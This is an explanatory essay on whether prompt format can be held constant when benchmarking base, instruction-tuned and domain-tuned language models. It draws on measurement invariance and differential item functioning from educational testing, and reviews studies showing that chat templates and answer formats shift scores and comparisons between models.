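# Can prompt format be held constant when comparing models with different training histories?

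## Training histories, prompt formats and measurement invariance

Evaluators usually compare two language models by giving both the same benchmark, a set of test questions, and counting the correct answers. The prompt is the input that contains a question, and its format is everything except the question's content: the layout, the instruction, any worked examples, and any markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Developers format their training inputs in quite different ways, and a model tends to do best on inputs that resemble the ones it was trained on. Two models that know equally much can therefore get different scores on exactly the same prompts.

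Educational testers faced this problem long ago with students who took mathematics tests in a language they did not speak at home. They defined exactly what a fair comparison requires, a condition called measurement invariance, and the definition applies fairly well to language models.

### How developers make the models

A model's training history is the sequence of training stages it has been through. In the first stage, pretraining, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. To produce text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. A base model treats its input as the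 opening of a document and continues it using the patterns it learned from documents of that kind.

Developers make an instruction-tuned model by further training a base model on requests paired with good replies. Often they add reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's own replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Most of this training text uses a chat template, a set of special tokens and role labels that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. Each model family has its own template. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it has learned that a reply comes after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. T0++ and Google's Flan-T5, two older instruction-tuned models, are exceptions that learned from plain-text instructions without chat markers.

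Developers make a domain-tuned model by training an existing model further on material from one field, such as medicine or law. How the model then responds to a prompt depends on that material. A model trained on journal articles still tends to continue documents, while one trained on thousands of exam questions with single-letter answers learns to respond with a single letter. A chat model trained further on a lot of plain medical text may lose some of its chat behavior. An evaluator therefore has to find out a model's native format, the one its training prepared it for, from its documentation or by trial.

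Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the line between pretraining and later tuning is increasingly blurred. A model released as "base" may already have been trained on many exam questions and chat transcripts.

Researchers use "base model" to mean two different things. Suppose a team trains an instruction-tuned model further on clinical notes and reports that the result beats "the base model" by five points. If the team means the instruction-tuned model it started from, both models have had the same chat training, and the gain comes from the content or format of the clinical stage. If the team means the original pretrained model, the gain combines the effects of two stages of training, and some of it may come from using a chat prompt, which the pretrained model never learned to answer. The terms are clearer if "base model" means a model with pretraining only and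 "parent model" means the starting point of any further tuning, such as the instruction-tuned model in this example.

### One question in four formats

An evaluator might ask a model which organ produces insulin, with the options liver, pancreas, kidney and spleen. The evaluator can present the question as plain text for the model to continue (completion format) or inside a chat template (chat format). Either format can include no worked examples (zero-shot prompting) or a few (few-shot prompting).

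| Format | What the input contains | Where the model starts writing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot completion | "Question: Which organ produces insulin? A. Liver B. Pancreas C. Kidney D. Spleen Answer:" | Right after "Answer:" |
| Few-shot completion | Three other questions in the same layout, each with its correct letter after "Answer:", then the insulin question | Right after the last "Answer:" |
| Zero-shot chat | A marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction to reply with one letter, the question and options, a marker that closes the turn | Right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn |
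| Few-shot chat | Three earlier exchanges inside the markers, with a question in each user's turn and a letter in each assistant's turn, then the insulin question in a new user's turn | Right after the last marker that opens the assistant's turn |

Even these four leave choices open. In few-shot chat, for instance, some evaluators put all the worked examples into a single user turn, which gives the model a different input from the one in the table.

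A base model continues a prompt as it would any other document. On the web and in textbooks, a question with four options is often one item in a list, with the answers at the back of the book, so a likely continuation after "D. Spleen" is the next question. Adding "Answer:" makes a letter more likely, though a blank line or a full sentence would also be a natural continuation. With three worked examples, the letter becomes by far the most probable next token. Chat markers may help a base model very little, because they may have appeared rarely or never in its training data.

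An instruction-tuned model can have the opposite problem. Given the bare completion format, it may write a sentence explaining that the pancreas produces insulin, and a scoring program that checks only for a letter right after "Answer:" will mark this as an error. In both cases, the evaluator learns nothing from the lost point about what the model knows of insulin.

### Measurement invariance in human testing

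The standard definition of measurement invariance comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to earlier work by Mellenbergh. With words in place of most of the symbols, it reads:

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

X stands for the observed scores, one for each item on the test. The trait is what the test should measure, such as skill in mathematics. Psychometricians call it latent because nobody can observe it directly. The group is the subpopulation a test-taker belongs to, defined for example by sex, age or home language. F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of getting any particular score or a lower one, so it describes the whole spread of scores as well as their average. The vertical bar means "given". The equation means that once an examiner knows a person's level of the trait,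 knowing the person's group does not help predict their scores. This has to hold at every level of the trait and for every group.

Groups can have different average scores under measurement invariance. Meredith assumes that trait and group are related. If one group has learned more mathematics, it scores higher on a good test, and invariance still holds. Invariance rules out a gap between members of different groups who are equally good at mathematics.

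Equal averages at each level of the trait would not be enough either. Meredith gives the example of an employer or college that selects by test score. If scores scatter more widely in one group, equally qualified people have different chances of being selected. He also warns that a test can be invariant between men and women but no longer invariant once the analyst divides each sex by age.

Measurement invariance fails at a single item when people from different groups, matched on the trait, differ in their chance of answering that item correctly. Testers call this differential item functioning (DIF). *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment* (Liu and Bradley, 2021) examined 76 mathematics items from PISA 2012, an international test of 15-year-olds, for DIF. In the United States sample, 4,196 students spoke the language of the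 test at home and 670 spoke another language. At least eight items showed DIF under all three statistical methods used, and all of these were harder for the second-language students. On one of them, the odds of a correct answer for second-language students were half those of other students with similar total scores. One of the methods also identified five items that were easier for the second-language students, perhaps because of what they had learned earlier in another language.

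An analysis of this kind locates the problem but doesn't prove its cause, for which an experiment is better. *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* (Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2010) tested whether simpler wording changes scores when the mathematics stays the same. Students within each class received one of two versions of the items at random. Education Week (2010) reported that the simpler wording helped English learners most, helped other students with weak English less, and did virtually nothing for proficient students. Testers call this pattern a differential boost. *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"* (DePascale and Gong, 2020) describes it as a way to check that a change in testing conditions removes an obstacle for the people who face it without changing what the test measures.

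Abedi, Lord and Hofstetter (1998), in *Impact of Selected Background Variables on Students’ NAEP Math Performance*, gave 1,394 eighth-graders, from schools with many Spanish speakers, the same mathematics items in one of three versions: the original English, simplified English, or Spanish. The simplified English helped all students, including those fluent in English, so it was not a clean differential boost. Students did worst on the Spanish version. Most of them had learned their mathematics in English, and further analysis suggested that students tend to do best in the language of their mathematics lessons. This finding is the closest human parallel to a model's native format, because how a student had learned mathematics seems to have mattered more than the student's own language.

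### Training history as the group

To carry the definition over, let the trait be medical knowledge and let the group be the training history. The prompt format is then a condition of testing, like the language of a booklet, and an evaluator has to ask about invariance separately for each format:

F(X | medical knowledge, training history) = F(X | medical knowledge), in a given format

The same hundred questions might satisfy measurement invariance in few-shot completion format and violate it in zero-shot chat format. Suppose a base model and an instruction-tuned model have each learned the answers to 70 of them. In zero-shot chat, the instruction-tuned model always gives a letter, while the base model gives one four times out of five and otherwise produces other text. Ignoring lucky guesses, the scores are 70 and 56, and the 14-point difference comes entirely from the format.

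Meredith argued that item bias probably depends on another latent variable that is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. That variable is command of English for the second-language student and familiarity with the format for the model. DePascale and Gong also list familiarity with item formats among the threats to comparing students' scores. Meredith's warning about finer groups applies too, since a prompt that is fair between base and instruction-tuned models in general may be unfair between two instruction-tuned models with different chat templates.

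Measurement invariance can fail even if an evaluator fixes every problem of format. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on law would raise a model's average score, but they argue that it would be absurd to conclude that the model's general intelligence had gone up. They hold that nobody can take invariance for granted when models differ in the amount and kind of fine-tuning. They accept a leaderboard as a ranking of performance on one dataset but object to reading its scores as measurements of a trait.

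An evaluator can put the same question to the same model in twenty formats without one attempt affecting the next, whereas a student who has seen a question in English can't meet it fresh in Spanish. This makes models easier to test than people, but matching them on ability is harder. DIF analysis compares test-takers of equal ability, so evaluators must establish that equality first. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, a 2026 study of multilingual benchmarks, treats "equal ability" across languages as ill-defined because the language of the test itself shifts a model's overall performance. The same difficulty arises when the format shifts the total score.

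### The same string or the same task

One way to hold prompt format constant is to test both models on an identical string. This is easy to check, and it stops an evaluator from giving a favoured model a better prompt. Educational testing relied on the same idea for most of the twentieth century, with the same content, conditions and scoring for everyone.

Format can also be constant in the sense that both models treat the string as the same task. Identical strings do not guarantee this. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and four instruction-tuned models identical items, each with two sentences and a question about them. Some questions asked, for example, whether the sentences had the same meaning, using pairs chosen so that judging whether the second sentence followed from the first would give the opposite answer.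 People mostly did what the question asked. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge whether the second sentence followed, whatever the instruction. GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent, and GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though erratically. These are old models, and newer ones may well do better.

Researchers in educational testing have argued that identical test conditions can be unfair. In *A “Conditional” Sense of Fairness in Assessment*, Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues (2013) write that "equivalent surface conditions may not provide equivalent evidence about examinees" and argue for matching test-takers with planned variants of a test. In *Standardization and UNDERSTANDardization in Educational Assessment*, Sireci (2020) calls for conditions flexible enough to measure each person as accurately as possible. For language models, that would mean giving each one its native format. Because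 the prompts would then differ, a sceptic could fairly ask whether one model got a more helpful one. If a prompt included three worked examples, for instance, they would show the model how to lay out its answer but might also teach it something about the subject.

The two kinds of constancy can therefore conflict, and which one to give up depends on what the evaluator wants to know. DePascale and Gong describe a similar dispute over reading tests that an adult reads aloud to the student. Reading aloud removes an obstacle if the test is meant to measure comprehension, but it removes the skill being tested if the test is meant to measure how well the student decodes words. An unfamiliar chat template is likewise an obstacle in a test of medical knowledge, but it is part of what is being tested when the evaluator wants to know how well a model handles whatever a user sends it.

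## Deciding what the comparison should hold constant

The right prompt format depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. Comparisons of models with different training histories usually support one of three claims: what a model can do at its best, how it behaves as deployed, or what one stage of training changed. Scores that support one of these claims can be misleading evidence for the others.

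### Three claims

A claim about capability is about what a model can do when someone prompts it well. A security team worried about malware needs this kind of claim, because an attacker can try many prompts and keep the one that works. A test can only show that a model can do at least as well as it scored. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that the results of developers' own safety tests depend on the developer's prompts, software and budget for further training, and that an outsider may get more out of the same model. If an evaluator finds a good prompt for one model and a mediocre one for another, each score is a valid lower bound, but the difference between the scores can be far too large or even have the wrong sign.

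A claim about deployed behavior is about how a model behaves where people use it. A hospital choosing between two chat assistants cares about the answers its staff will get to the messages they send, so a better answer to a prompt that nobody there would write is of little use.

A claim about training is about the effect of one stage. If a team trains a parent model further on clinical notes and wants to know whether it learned any medicine from them, the parent and the further-trained model should differ only in that stage.

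*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) advises researchers to decide first what type of claim they are making, because that determines what evidence they need. It also warns that evaluators who compare several models may have to establish measurement invariance before they interpret a difference in scores as a difference in the trait. Many published evaluations don't give readers enough information to tell which claim the scores could support. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a large audit of papers that test language models, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on. It argues that a capability claim applies only to the configuration tested unless evaluators report how they prompted and equipped the model.

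### One pair of models, four different leads

In an invented example, an evaluator gives a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same medical questions in two formats. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Few-shot completion | Zero-shot chat | Better of the two | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 60 | 68 | 68 | 64 |
| Base model | 62 | 41 | 62 | 51.5 |
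| Tuned model's lead | −2 | +27 | +6 | +12.5 |

Depending on the column, instruction tuning lowered performance slightly, raised it enormously, or had an effect somewhere in between. All four leads come from the same four scores, and none involves a mistake.

One model's lead over the other differs between formats because changing the format affects the two models differently. The format-by-model interaction measures this as the lead in one format minus the lead in the other.

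Interaction = (68 − 41) − (60 − 62) = 27 − (−2) = 29 points

Calculating the change within each model first gives the same result. Moving from completion to chat raises the tuned model's score by 8 points and lowers the base model's by 21, and 8 − (−21) is again 29.

A format that is equally hard for both models does not affect the comparison. If chat had lowered each model's score by 10 points, the lead would have been the same in both formats and the interaction would have been zero. The average effect of a format can therefore be a poor guide to whether it affects the comparison. In the example, chat lowers the two models' average score by only 6.5 points, although the interaction is 29 points.

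The size of the interaction doesn't show which format is fair or what caused the interaction. The two formats differ in both chat markers and worked examples. To separate the two causes, the evaluator would also have to run few-shot chat and zero-shot completion.

Interactions this large do occur. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) tested some of its 30 models on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, using three ways of presenting the options. In the joint method, the model sees all the options and picks one. In the separate method, the evaluator submits each option in its own prompt and takes the one the model gives the highest probability. A calibrated version of the separate method corrects for how probable each option is on its own. The table gives the results for OPT, which had no instruction tuning, and for an instruction-tuned model from Anthropic.

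| | Joint | Separate | Separate, calibrated | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-LM (52 billion parameters) | 69.6 | 44.4 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| OPT (175 billion parameters) | 30.9 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Anthropic-LM's lead | +38.7 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +11.0 |

The interaction between the joint and calibrated methods is 41.5 points. The two models differ in developer and size as well as tuning, so the numbers do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. But the joint method gave Anthropic's model its best score and the other five models in this experiment their worst.

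### Five policies

An evaluator can respond to such an interaction in at least five ways. The table lists the claim each policy serves best and the lead it would produce in the invented example.

| Policy | Claim it serves best | Tuned model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| The same string for every model | Deployed behavior, where all models will receive that string; effects of training, if repeated in several formats | +27 or −2 |
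| Each model's native format | Deployed behavior, where developers build each product around its model | +6 |
| The best prompt found for each model | Capability | +6 |
| An average over many formats | Deployed behavior, where users write their own prompts | +12.5 |
| Equal training before testing | Capability after preparation; what a training stage added beyond familiarity with the test | Needs a new experiment |

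**Giving every model the same string** is easy to check and hard to rig, which is still the strongest case for it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* adopted this policy, with simple, generic prompts, partly to encourage developers to build models that respond to plain language without special wording for each one. The main weakness, which the same study acknowledged, is that one string may suit some models much better than others. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, accordingly calls for test conditions that suit every model and put none at a disadvantage.

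Identical strings can still be enough to establish the direction of an effect. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well models' preferences matched a reference ranking, giving base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 the same plain prompt. The tuned version came out ahead at every model size, and did so again when the test was repeated with Qwen's chat template, but two of the tuned models then had much larger margins. In this case, the plain prompt was a reliable guide to the direction of the difference but not to its size.

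*LLM DNA* (2025) goes further and argues that leaving out chat templates makes comparisons between base and chat models fairer. Its evidence is that a method for detecting related models became 1 to 3% more accurate without the templates. This benefit may not carry over to tests of knowledge, because a tuned model may well behave more like its parent without its template. That would make the relationship easier to detect but could also hide what the tuning changed.

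Giving every model the same prompt string sometimes also gives each one its native format. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned three base models on data in one chat template and tested every resulting model with it, but four of the eight benchmarks used plain text.

One policy is to test each model in its native format, just as students might be tested in the language of their mathematics lessons. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) did this by asking instruction-tuned models a direct question, inside their chat template where they had one, and giving base models a statement to complete. The opening instructions were the same for all models.

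The main weakness of using different prompts is that they can give different amounts of help. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested base models with worked examples and instruction-tuned models without them. They considered a direct comparison of the scores unfair to the base models, because a base model saw only a few examples of the task, while instruction tuning had included far more relevant data. So they studied whether the two kinds of model did well on the same tasks, and found a significant correlation.

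The native format is not always the best one, either. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without each model's own chat template, keeping the prompt's content fixed. The template lowered the accuracy of all six, usually substantially.

**The best prompt found for each model.** Companies that build a product on a model usually adjust the prompt until it works well, so a score from an optimized prompt is closer to what they will get, and to the best the model can do. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, call this application-centric evaluation, and call evaluation with one fixed prompt model-centric. They optimized the instructions for five models on eight datasets and compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, about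 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The mean tau was 0.23. It was 0.36 on the three datasets where they also optimized the worked examples. With five models, a couple of swaps change tau a lot, and the researchers ran each optimization only once, so chance may explain some of the reordering.

Better prompts can narrow or widen the gaps between models. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks. When each model had its best method, the rankings changed on five benchmarks. The average gap between the top two models, o3 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from about 6 points to 3, but their gap on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, grew from 0.6 points to 4.3.

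This policy's weakness is that nobody knows whether the best prompt found is the best possible. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved more chess puzzles with a prompt optimized for another model than with the best one optimized for itself. Unequal search effort makes the problem worse. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults was enough to change its leaderboard rank. An evaluator who follows this policy therefore has to give every model the same search procedure and budget.

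**Averaging over many formats** keeps one lucky or unlucky wording from deciding the result. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends the average to developers presenting a new model, and the maximum over prompts to those who will put the model behind one fixed instruction. The two measures can differ widely. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first by maximum score at 0.74, but their averages over all the wordings were 0.17 and 0.15, respectively. Running so many prompts is less of an obstacle than it used to be, since the method in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) estimates performance across more than 100 prompts from a limited number of runs.

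The weakness of averaging is that the result depends on which formats the evaluator includes. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example adds two more chat formats that give the same scores as the first. The average lead becomes (27 + 27 + 27 − 2) / 4, or 19.75 points. With three completion formats and one chat format, it would be 5.25. An average describes deployed behavior only if the mix of formats resembles the mix users send.

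**Equal training before testing.** The evaluator gives every model the same task-relevant training, then scores them. This addresses the cause of the problem, unequal preparation, while the other policies try to work around it. If both models in the example scored about 70 after equal training, most of the 27-point lead in chat would look like familiarity with the format or the task, which a little practice could supply.

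This policy can't support a claim about deployed behavior, because the evaluator is no longer scoring the models people use. It can also erase the effect the evaluator wants to study. If the training stage being studied taught a model something that the equal training also teaches, the two models will perform equally well even though the stage worked. The evaluator also needs permission and the technical means to train each model, which developers of closed models may not give.

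### When a format effect is not bias

When a claim is about deployed behavior, the deployed format is part of what the evaluator is measuring. If the hospital's software sends bare questions in a chat template and could use either model, the 27-point lead is the difference its staff would experience. The trait being measured is skill at answering medical questions in this format, and the base model has less of it. Switching to few-shot completion to make the comparison fairer would mislead the hospital about how the models differ in its own software.

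If the hospital concludes from the same 27 points that the base model knows less medicine, the comparison is biased. The 27 points are also misleading if the test format differs from the deployed one. Many products add their own instructions or worked examples to what the user types. If the hospital's software added three worked examples without the hospital noticing, a zero-shot test would not match the deployed format.

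Claims about deployed behavior often concern propensities, a model's tendencies, such as taking risks or answering when it is unsure. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more of a capability always helps, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. They describe a model that prefers red objects and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly. Searching for the highest-scoring prompt is the wrong way to measure a tendency like this, because a good enough prompt might suppress it. The evaluator has to decide which settings matter and test the model in those.

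When the claim is about training, the interaction between model and format may be the finding. A gain of 27 points in zero-shot chat and a loss of 2 in few-shot completion suggest that the tuning made the model better at answering requests but added little or no medical knowledge. The difference in any one format would not show this, so researchers studying a training stage should test both models in several formats and report all the scores. For the team with the clinical notes, a similar gain in every format would suggest new medical knowledge, while a gain only in the format of the notes would suggest that the model had mostly learned the format.

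### Answers a model gives and answers it can reach

Even in a single format, a claim about capability and a claim about deployed behavior can come apart. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, call a question realized if the model's default procedure produces the right answer. They call it reachable if at least one of a fixed number of attempts, K, is right. For a set of n questions this gives two scores:

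Realized score = (questions the default procedure answers correctly) / n

Reachable score = (questions with at least one correct answer in K attempts) / n

They used these scores to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades each reply by checking its final answer. Two base models and their trained versions, DAPO and SimpleRL-Zero, answered the same 300 questions from each of the mathematics sets DART-Math and GSM8K, with K = 200. They kept the answer formats, sampling settings and grading rules the same before and after training. The table shows the DART-Math results and smaller comparisons that used 150 questions and K = 64.

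| Starting model and training | Realized, before → after | Reachable, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 55.0 → 69.7 | 96.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning (SimpleRL-Zero) | 68.3 → 80.3 | 94.0 → 93.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, full instruction tuning | 72.0 → 68.7 | 83.3 → 82.7 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 12.7 → 25.3 | 74.0 → 60.7 |
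| OLMo, full instruction tuning | 12.7 → 67.3 | 74.0 → 85.3 |

For DAPO, the realized score rose by 14.7 points and the reachable score fell by 13.3, or 40 questions. Doubling the number of attempts to 400, on 150 questions, did not close the gap. The base model could already reach every question that DAPO and SimpleRL-Zero newly got right, on either set, and training was most likely to help where the base model had already sampled the right answer often. The reachable scores suggest that DAPO's training made the model more reliable on questions it could already reach, but somewhat reduced the number it could reach. An evaluator who looked only at default answers would conclude that the training had added mathematical ability. The pattern seen with reinforcement learning does not hold in every case, since full instruction tuning raised both of OLMo's scores.

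Reachability can understate capability because, as Li and colleagues stress, a model may still be able to answer a question that it gets wrong in all K attempts. It can also overstate capability, because the evaluator needs the answer key to pick out the correct attempt. With eight attempts per question on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer to 44.7% of questions, but its most common answer was correct for only 18.7%. The reachable score is most relevant to users who can check answers easily, for instance by running code. It is of little use for multiple-choice questions, where random guessing among four options would reach the correct answer to 90% of questions in eight attempts.

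Prompt format affected these results too. The researchers took questions that a base model could answer correctly but did not by default, 125 from GSM8K and 85 from DART-Math. The trained model answered 46.4% and 28.2% of them in its native format, but only 19.2% and 14.1% with the base model's prompt. At least half of this gain therefore depended on the trained model using its own format, and the rest remained when both models had the same prompt.

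## How one prompt affects differently trained models

Changing a prompt's format can greatly change a model's score, even when the prompt's meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied features such as separators, spacing and capitalization in few-shot prompts. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between equivalent formats. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so the researchers questioned comparisons that rely on one arbitrarily chosen format.

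An ill-suited format can lower a score in three ways. As with the insulin question, a model may continue the text instead of answering, or answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. It may also answer in the right form but make more mistakes because the input looks unlike its training data. Anyone who reads the outputs will notice an extra quiz question or a paragraph in place of a letter, but a wrong letter caused by the format looks the same as one caused by a lack of knowledge.

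### Continuing the text instead of answering

Whether a base model answers a question given without a template seems to depend on its pretraining data. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition mathematics questions with no template, and another language model judged whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. They repeated the test with the chat template of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and with the R1 template, which describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons first and then answers between tags.

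Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without one. The three Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering every question. Qwen2.5-Math's developers included question-and-answer pairs from chat models in its pretraining data, and Liu and colleagues suspect the developers joined each question to its answer as continuous text. If so, a question without a template would be close to the format these models saw in pretraining, even though their developers call them base models.

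In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same prompt, the bare question, for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2%, Llama-3.1-8B solved 1.6%, and Llama's instruction-tuned version solved 43.6%. Tuning may have taught Llama some mathematics, but much of the improvement probably came from learning to answer at all. Liu and colleagues found that every base model they tested could solve some problems within eight attempts when given a suitable template.

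### Answering in the wrong form

A model can recognise a task and still be marked wrong because its answer isn't in the required form. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained T5, an older Google model, on instructions for several hundred tasks and tested it on new ones. On the new classification tasks, which accept only certain labels as answers, the untuned model produced a permitted label 27% of the time. After training on one example per task, it did so 97% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%.

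Random guessing among the permitted labels scored 42.6%, so almost all of the gain could have come from learning to reply with a label, rather than getting better at choosing the right one. Accuracy reached 52% with 200 examples per task, so further training taught more than how to reply with a label.

This kind of failure can reverse a ranking. Kung and Peng compared TK-Instruct, which was tuned on the instruction collection the test came from, with T0, which was tuned on a different one.

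| | Permitted labels | Accuracy, free answers | Accuracy, only permitted labels possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% | 51.3% |
| TK-Instruct | 96.2% | 44.3% | 47.1% |

T0 trailed the other model by 10 points and did worse than random guessing. When the researchers restricted both models to the permitted labels, without changing either model's weights, T0 led by 4 points.

They also compared LLaMA-7B with Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of it. On the classification tasks, LLaMA scored 4.4% and Alpaca 45.1%. After both were trained on the same instruction collection, LLaMA scored 59.2% and Alpaca 59.3%. LLaMA seems to have learned from that training what had given Alpaca its 41-point lead.

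These are small, old models, but more recent ones can fail in similar ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeated itself at the end of up to about 20% of its responses on MATH-500. The rate was about 40% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 2% for an instruction-tuned Llama model. Such repetition can keep a scorer from finding the final answer. *Same Answer, New Box*, a 2026 study of answer formats, examines how much of the apparent gain from training comes from changes in the form of the answer.

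### Answering worse on unfamiliar input

Chat templates can lower the scores of models that answer well without them. Wu and colleagues tested models on the same MATH-500 questions with and without each model's official chat template, always taking the most probable next token.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | No template | Chat template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 72.2 | 50.6 | −21.6 |
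| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 83.6 | 82.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 67.6 | 40.0 | −27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 72.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 43.6 | 38.8 | −4.8 |

With the template, instruction tuning appears to have added 32.2 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score. Without the template, the tuned model leads the base model by 5.2 points. The format-by-model interaction is therefore 27 points, almost all of it because the base model scores much lower with the template. The tuned Llama model did slightly worse in its own template, another sign that a model's native format isn't always best.

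Part of the drop may occur because a chat template puts unfamiliar text around problems the model has memorized, making them harder to recall. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, so the problems had almost certainly been in its training data. From these incomplete problems, it still reached the right answer 53.6% of the time without the template, but only 20.2% of the time with it.

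Memory doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, though. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of 100 problems, the model could not complete any of the truncated questions. Adding the template still lowered its accuracy there from 9.5% to 5.8%, averaged over 16 attempts. The relative loss is larger than on MATH-500, but it is a rough estimate because the model gave so few correct answers.

None of these scores fully separates worse reasoning from answers in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues recorded 0.0% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the R1 template and 69.0% with no template. The template is unlikely to have removed all of the model's mathematical ability, so much of the drop is more likely due to the scorer failing to find answers than to worse reasoning.

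*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used a method that leaves much less room for such failures. The researchers gave 41 open models short stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. The first character sees the move in some versions but not in others. Each story breaks off at a point such as "David thinks the wine is in the". Instead of having the model write an answer, the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the two locations.

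The researchers gave all 41 models the same unfinished stories to control the exact prompt. This might have disadvantaged instruction-tuned models, so they retested the 21 tuned ones in their native format. They put each story in the model's own chat template, added a question at the end, such as where David thinks the wine is, and began the assistant's reply with the original unfinished sentence. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. The highest score in either format, about 74%, was still below the human average of 82.7%, so the main conclusion that no model matched people did not change.

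The same 2.6 points matter more when comparing tuned models with base models. The average for all 41 models was 56.4%, which implies about 53% for the 20 base models. The tuned models' lead therefore grows from about 6 points to about 9 when they get their native format. Neither figure is a good estimate of tuning's effect, because the base group includes the Pythia models, which have no tuned versions in the sample. But Trott and colleagues also reported that instruction tuning did not significantly predict accuracy once they controlled for model size and amount of training data. That finding comes from results in the shared format, and a format effect could more easily change it than the comparison with people.

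### Training gains measured from a low baseline

If a template lowers a model's score before training, and training then accustoms the model to the template, the recovery looks like new ability. Liu and colleagues showed this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning separately in each of three formats. The three versions started from very different scores but, given a suitable set of training questions, all ended at roughly 40% on average over five mathematics benchmarks.

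| Format in training and testing | Before (%) | After (%) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | about 40 | about 32 |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2 | about 40 | about 16 |
| No template | 33.1 | about 40 | about 7 |

A researcher who used only the R1 template would report more than four times the gain of one who used no template, although both would end up with about equally good models. Liu and colleagues concluded that the templates destroyed ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilt.

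In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, from about 49% to about 70%, while correct rewards raised it by 28.8 points, to about 78%. Wu and colleagues got 72.2% from the same model without this training, just by leaving out the chat template. They concluded that the apparent gains largely reflected adaptation to the template, though some of the gain from correct rewards remains over this higher baseline.

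Wu and colleagues mainly attribute the effect of random rewards to the model having memorised the benchmark. They argue that training taught it the answer format and made already likely tokens more likely, and on MATH-500 these tokens often belonged to remembered answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards produced no reliable gain.

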